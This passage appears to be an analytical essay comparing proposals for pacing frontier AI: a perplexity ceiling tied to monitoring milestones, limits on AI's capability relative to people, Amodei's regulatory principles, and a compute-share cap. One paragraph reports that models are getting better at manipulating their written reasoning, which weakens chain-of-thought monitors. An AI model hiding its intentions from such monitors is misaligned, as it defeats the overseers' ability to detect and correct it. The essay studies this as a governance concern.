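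and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, which are usual in this field.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
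| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | a later model he doesn't name | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | expected next | about 2.0 | new capabilities he can't predict |

Perplexity has two advantages over the quantities OpenAI named in 2023. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in training methods, since a model that learns more from the same number of operations gets a lower score. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone for this reason. Unlike benchmark scores, it is also available during pre-training, so a developer can stop when it falls to the limit.

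Pachocki cared most about the period when AI does much of the research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and the results changed abruptly once it used the model that scored about 0.76. He thought something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027, with AI finding simple improvements that people had missed for years. Progress on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. A limit on perplexity, unlike one on compute, would cover these improvements whether people or AI systems found them. So far the evidence for such sudden progress is modest. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributed most of that to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

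### From a speed limit to a conditional ceiling

In May 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested a limit on speed. If c is the capability of the best model, r the agreed yearly increase and t the number of years since the start, the rule was

c(t) ≤ c(0) + r × t

Time alone raises this ceiling. Pachocki's rule contains no clock. Because a lower perplexity means a stronger model, his ceiling on capability is a floor under perplexity:

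log-perplexity ≥ L₁ until milestone M₁, then ≥ L₂ until milestone M₂, and so on

Developers would first agree on a measure, a value for L₁ and a definition of M₁. They could train as fast as they liked until a model reached L₁, but would then have to stop until somebody had achieved M₁, however long that took. After that, the next limit, L₂, would apply.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best model is at 0.76, L₁ is 0.70, L₂ is 0.65, and researchers take two years to reach the milestone. Without a speed limit, developers might reach 0.70 in three months. They would then wait 21 months for the milestone and could go on to 0.65 soon afterwards. Under a speed limit of 0.03 a year, they would reach 0.70 only at the end of the second year and 0.65 about 20 months later.

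The ceiling gives safety researchers 21 months with the model they are worried about, the kind of long interval between the first superhuman AI and the next that Alexander hoped for in 2023. The speed limit gives everyone else the steadier change that Altman wanted in 2023, while a ceiling does not help them before developers reach it or just after it rises. Because the two policies differ, the Hindustan Times headline *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* is misleading, although the article correctly describes a cap.

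A ceiling handles unused computing power better than a limit that ends on a fixed date. Developers would still build up chips and better methods while they waited, but they could jump only as far as L₂. They would also have a commercial reason to pay for monitoring research, because it would be the only way to get permission to continue. For the same reason, they would be tempted to declare the milestone achieved too early. The industry's average pace would depend entirely on the milestones. The ceiling might never slow anybody down if monitoring improved quickly, but it would become a permanent ban if monitoring never improved enough.

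Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a reasoning model's written steps for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI tries not to train the written reasoning directly, so that a model has no incentive to hide its intentions there. In September Pachocki wrote that the company could rely on these monitors less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pre-training makes them much smarter even without written reasoning.

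The last reason makes perplexity a more natural measure for this purpose than it first appears. Chain-of-thought monitors are least able to detect improvements from pre-training, so it makes sense to pause further pre-training gains until a better monitor exists. But Pachocki did not explain how well that monitor would have to work, or who would judge it.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki listed four difficulties with his measure. The most serious is that perplexity does not register gains from step-by-step reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that the figures OpenAI published with the essay show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Yet GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, already scored about 24 points above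 GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. A 2023 agreement not to go noticeably beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have prohibited GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed nearly all the progress that reasoning brought. Pachocki could reply that monitors can at least read the reasoning behind that progress. He also proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity but did not name them.

Laboratories are also hard to compare because they use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula above add up to −100 for both. If one developer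 splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, the first model scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have passed the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix that problem, but the training mixture would still affect the scores. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, so a developer that trained on more code would look stronger, and one that wanted to stay under a limit could train on less of it. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test. An agreement would need a common set of text that no developer had trained on, which the verifier would have to keep secret and replace from time to time.

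thezvi thinks the numbers needn't be comparable at first, because the change between models in the same family matters most. This is a good point in favour of the 2023 approach. A rule that limited how much each developer's own score could improve in a year would need no common test, whereas a common ceiling does. Like any limit based on a company's own past, though, it would keep the leader in front.

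Perplexity also has an unknown floor. Part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same move would remove only 15%. Equal reductions in perplexity could therefore bring very different gains in capability, and nobody setting L₂ would know how different.

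The fourth difficulty is that the score does not correspond to any useful task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. He can say that something new probably happens between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for it today. That is a reason to set the first limit just below that range, though he didn't propose doing so.

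Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the chart's shape was an artefact of measurement. thezvi thought this possible but unlikely, and noted that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many kinds of pacing, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for telling the public more than Anthropic had.

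### Limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days after the essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, they proposed two principles for industry standards. One, which is close to Pachocki's, would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the models. They called perplexity the nearest thing OpenAI has to a model's IQ.

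The other principle, which is new, calls for evolving limits on the gap between AI and people, because even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. A developer that had solved monitoring would satisfy Pachocki's condition but might still have to stop under this principle. Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grew, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

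That gap seems hard to measure. Perplexity compares models with one another. In September Pachocki had written that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI's capability gets harder to judge as it overtakes people in more areas. Altman also did not make clear whether "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI's help. If they do, the limit would rise whenever AI tools improved. He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

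| Text | Quantity | Trigger | Parties | Enforcer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | growth of compute for new models | "at some point" | the most advanced developers | none | none |
| May 2023 | yearly growth of frontier capability | none | the leading developers | a new international organisation | "a certain rate" |
| July 2026 | rate of AI advancement | "at some point in the future" | "the world" | tools still to be built, with US leadership | none |
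| September 2026 | development or scaling | a safety bar that developers can't otherwise meet | frontier labs | auditors, governments or international bodies | none |
| 22 November 2026 | perplexity and other measurements | the limit holds until a monitoring milestone | frontier developers | none | none |
| 30 November 2026 | AI's capability relative to people | thresholds rise with safeguards and human capabilities | frontier developers | none | for society to decide |

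The November texts have the clearest measure and condition of the six, but are less specific than the May 2023 post about who would enforce the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. He also did not say what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit, or how the agreement would treat companies that never joined, including developers of open models.

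The day after the essay appeared, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public reply from other labs. Under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, the leading companies had already agreed to develop common safety standards, and Altman suggested that this work could include a discussion of perplexity. OpenAI also made a concession in advance by publishing its scores, which Pachocki acknowledged show competitors more clearly where the company stands. It had made no comparable concession in 2023.

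### Amodei's call for a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 study of compute, also published a proposal on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants development to slow down enough to be safe. He asked for legislation, whereas Altman and Brockman described shared industry standards.

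Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles. Companies would have to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model, when they begin to use it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait. The authorities could stop a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard.

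The last principle is a conditional ceiling, like Pachocki's, but with an official to enforce it. The waiting period is a numerical speed limit. If each model had to wait for its predecessor, 60 days would allow at most six generations a year and 90 days at most four, before counting training time. Amodei's rule would therefore begin to slow development at roughly twice the pace of 2024, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt only at five times that pace. Amodei's rule would not limit the size of each step, and a developer could keep using older models for research while it waited.

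Anthropic tried a weaker version itself, with a 14-day wait after training ends. It also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, though small-scale research continued. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. A limit that let compute double each year would cause the same delay in under three months.

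Amodei's proposal has a numerical limit and an enforcer but no agreed measure of capability. According to thezvi, Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities to perplexity, but he complains that the company has not named a concrete alternative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also doubts that the required tests and audits would have any real force, and writes that labs that had promised evaluators employee-like access were not fully granting it.

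Others wanted much stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judged Amodei's plan more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but quoted Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, which made legislation more likely, but President Trump opposed broad restrictions.

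### A cap on the share of compute

In the same month, the AI Futures Project proposed a limit on compute, the quantity Altman had chosen in February 2023. Under its proposal, no more than 15% of compute should go to capabilities research, with outside verification. This limits how developers divide their compute, so they could comply without leaving any chips idle by using the rest for safety research or customers.

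The figure is stricter than it looks. OpenAI devoted half of its compute to research in 2025. If nearly all of that half went to capabilities, a company that divided its compute the same way would have to cut its capabilities research compute by a factor of 3.3. Under the square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, its research would at first advance about 45% more slowly.

But the compute allowed under a fixed share grows with the total. The world's AI computing capacity grows each year by about the same factor as the cut, so a company that kept pace with it would have as much compute for capabilities research after one year as before the cut, and more than three times as much a year later. A share cap would therefore set developers back by about a year's growth in compute and then let them continue at the old rate, unless the agreement also lowered the percentage over time. Altman's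 2023 limit, by contrast, would have had little effect at first and a larger effect each year. The AI Futures Project's verifier would still have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research.
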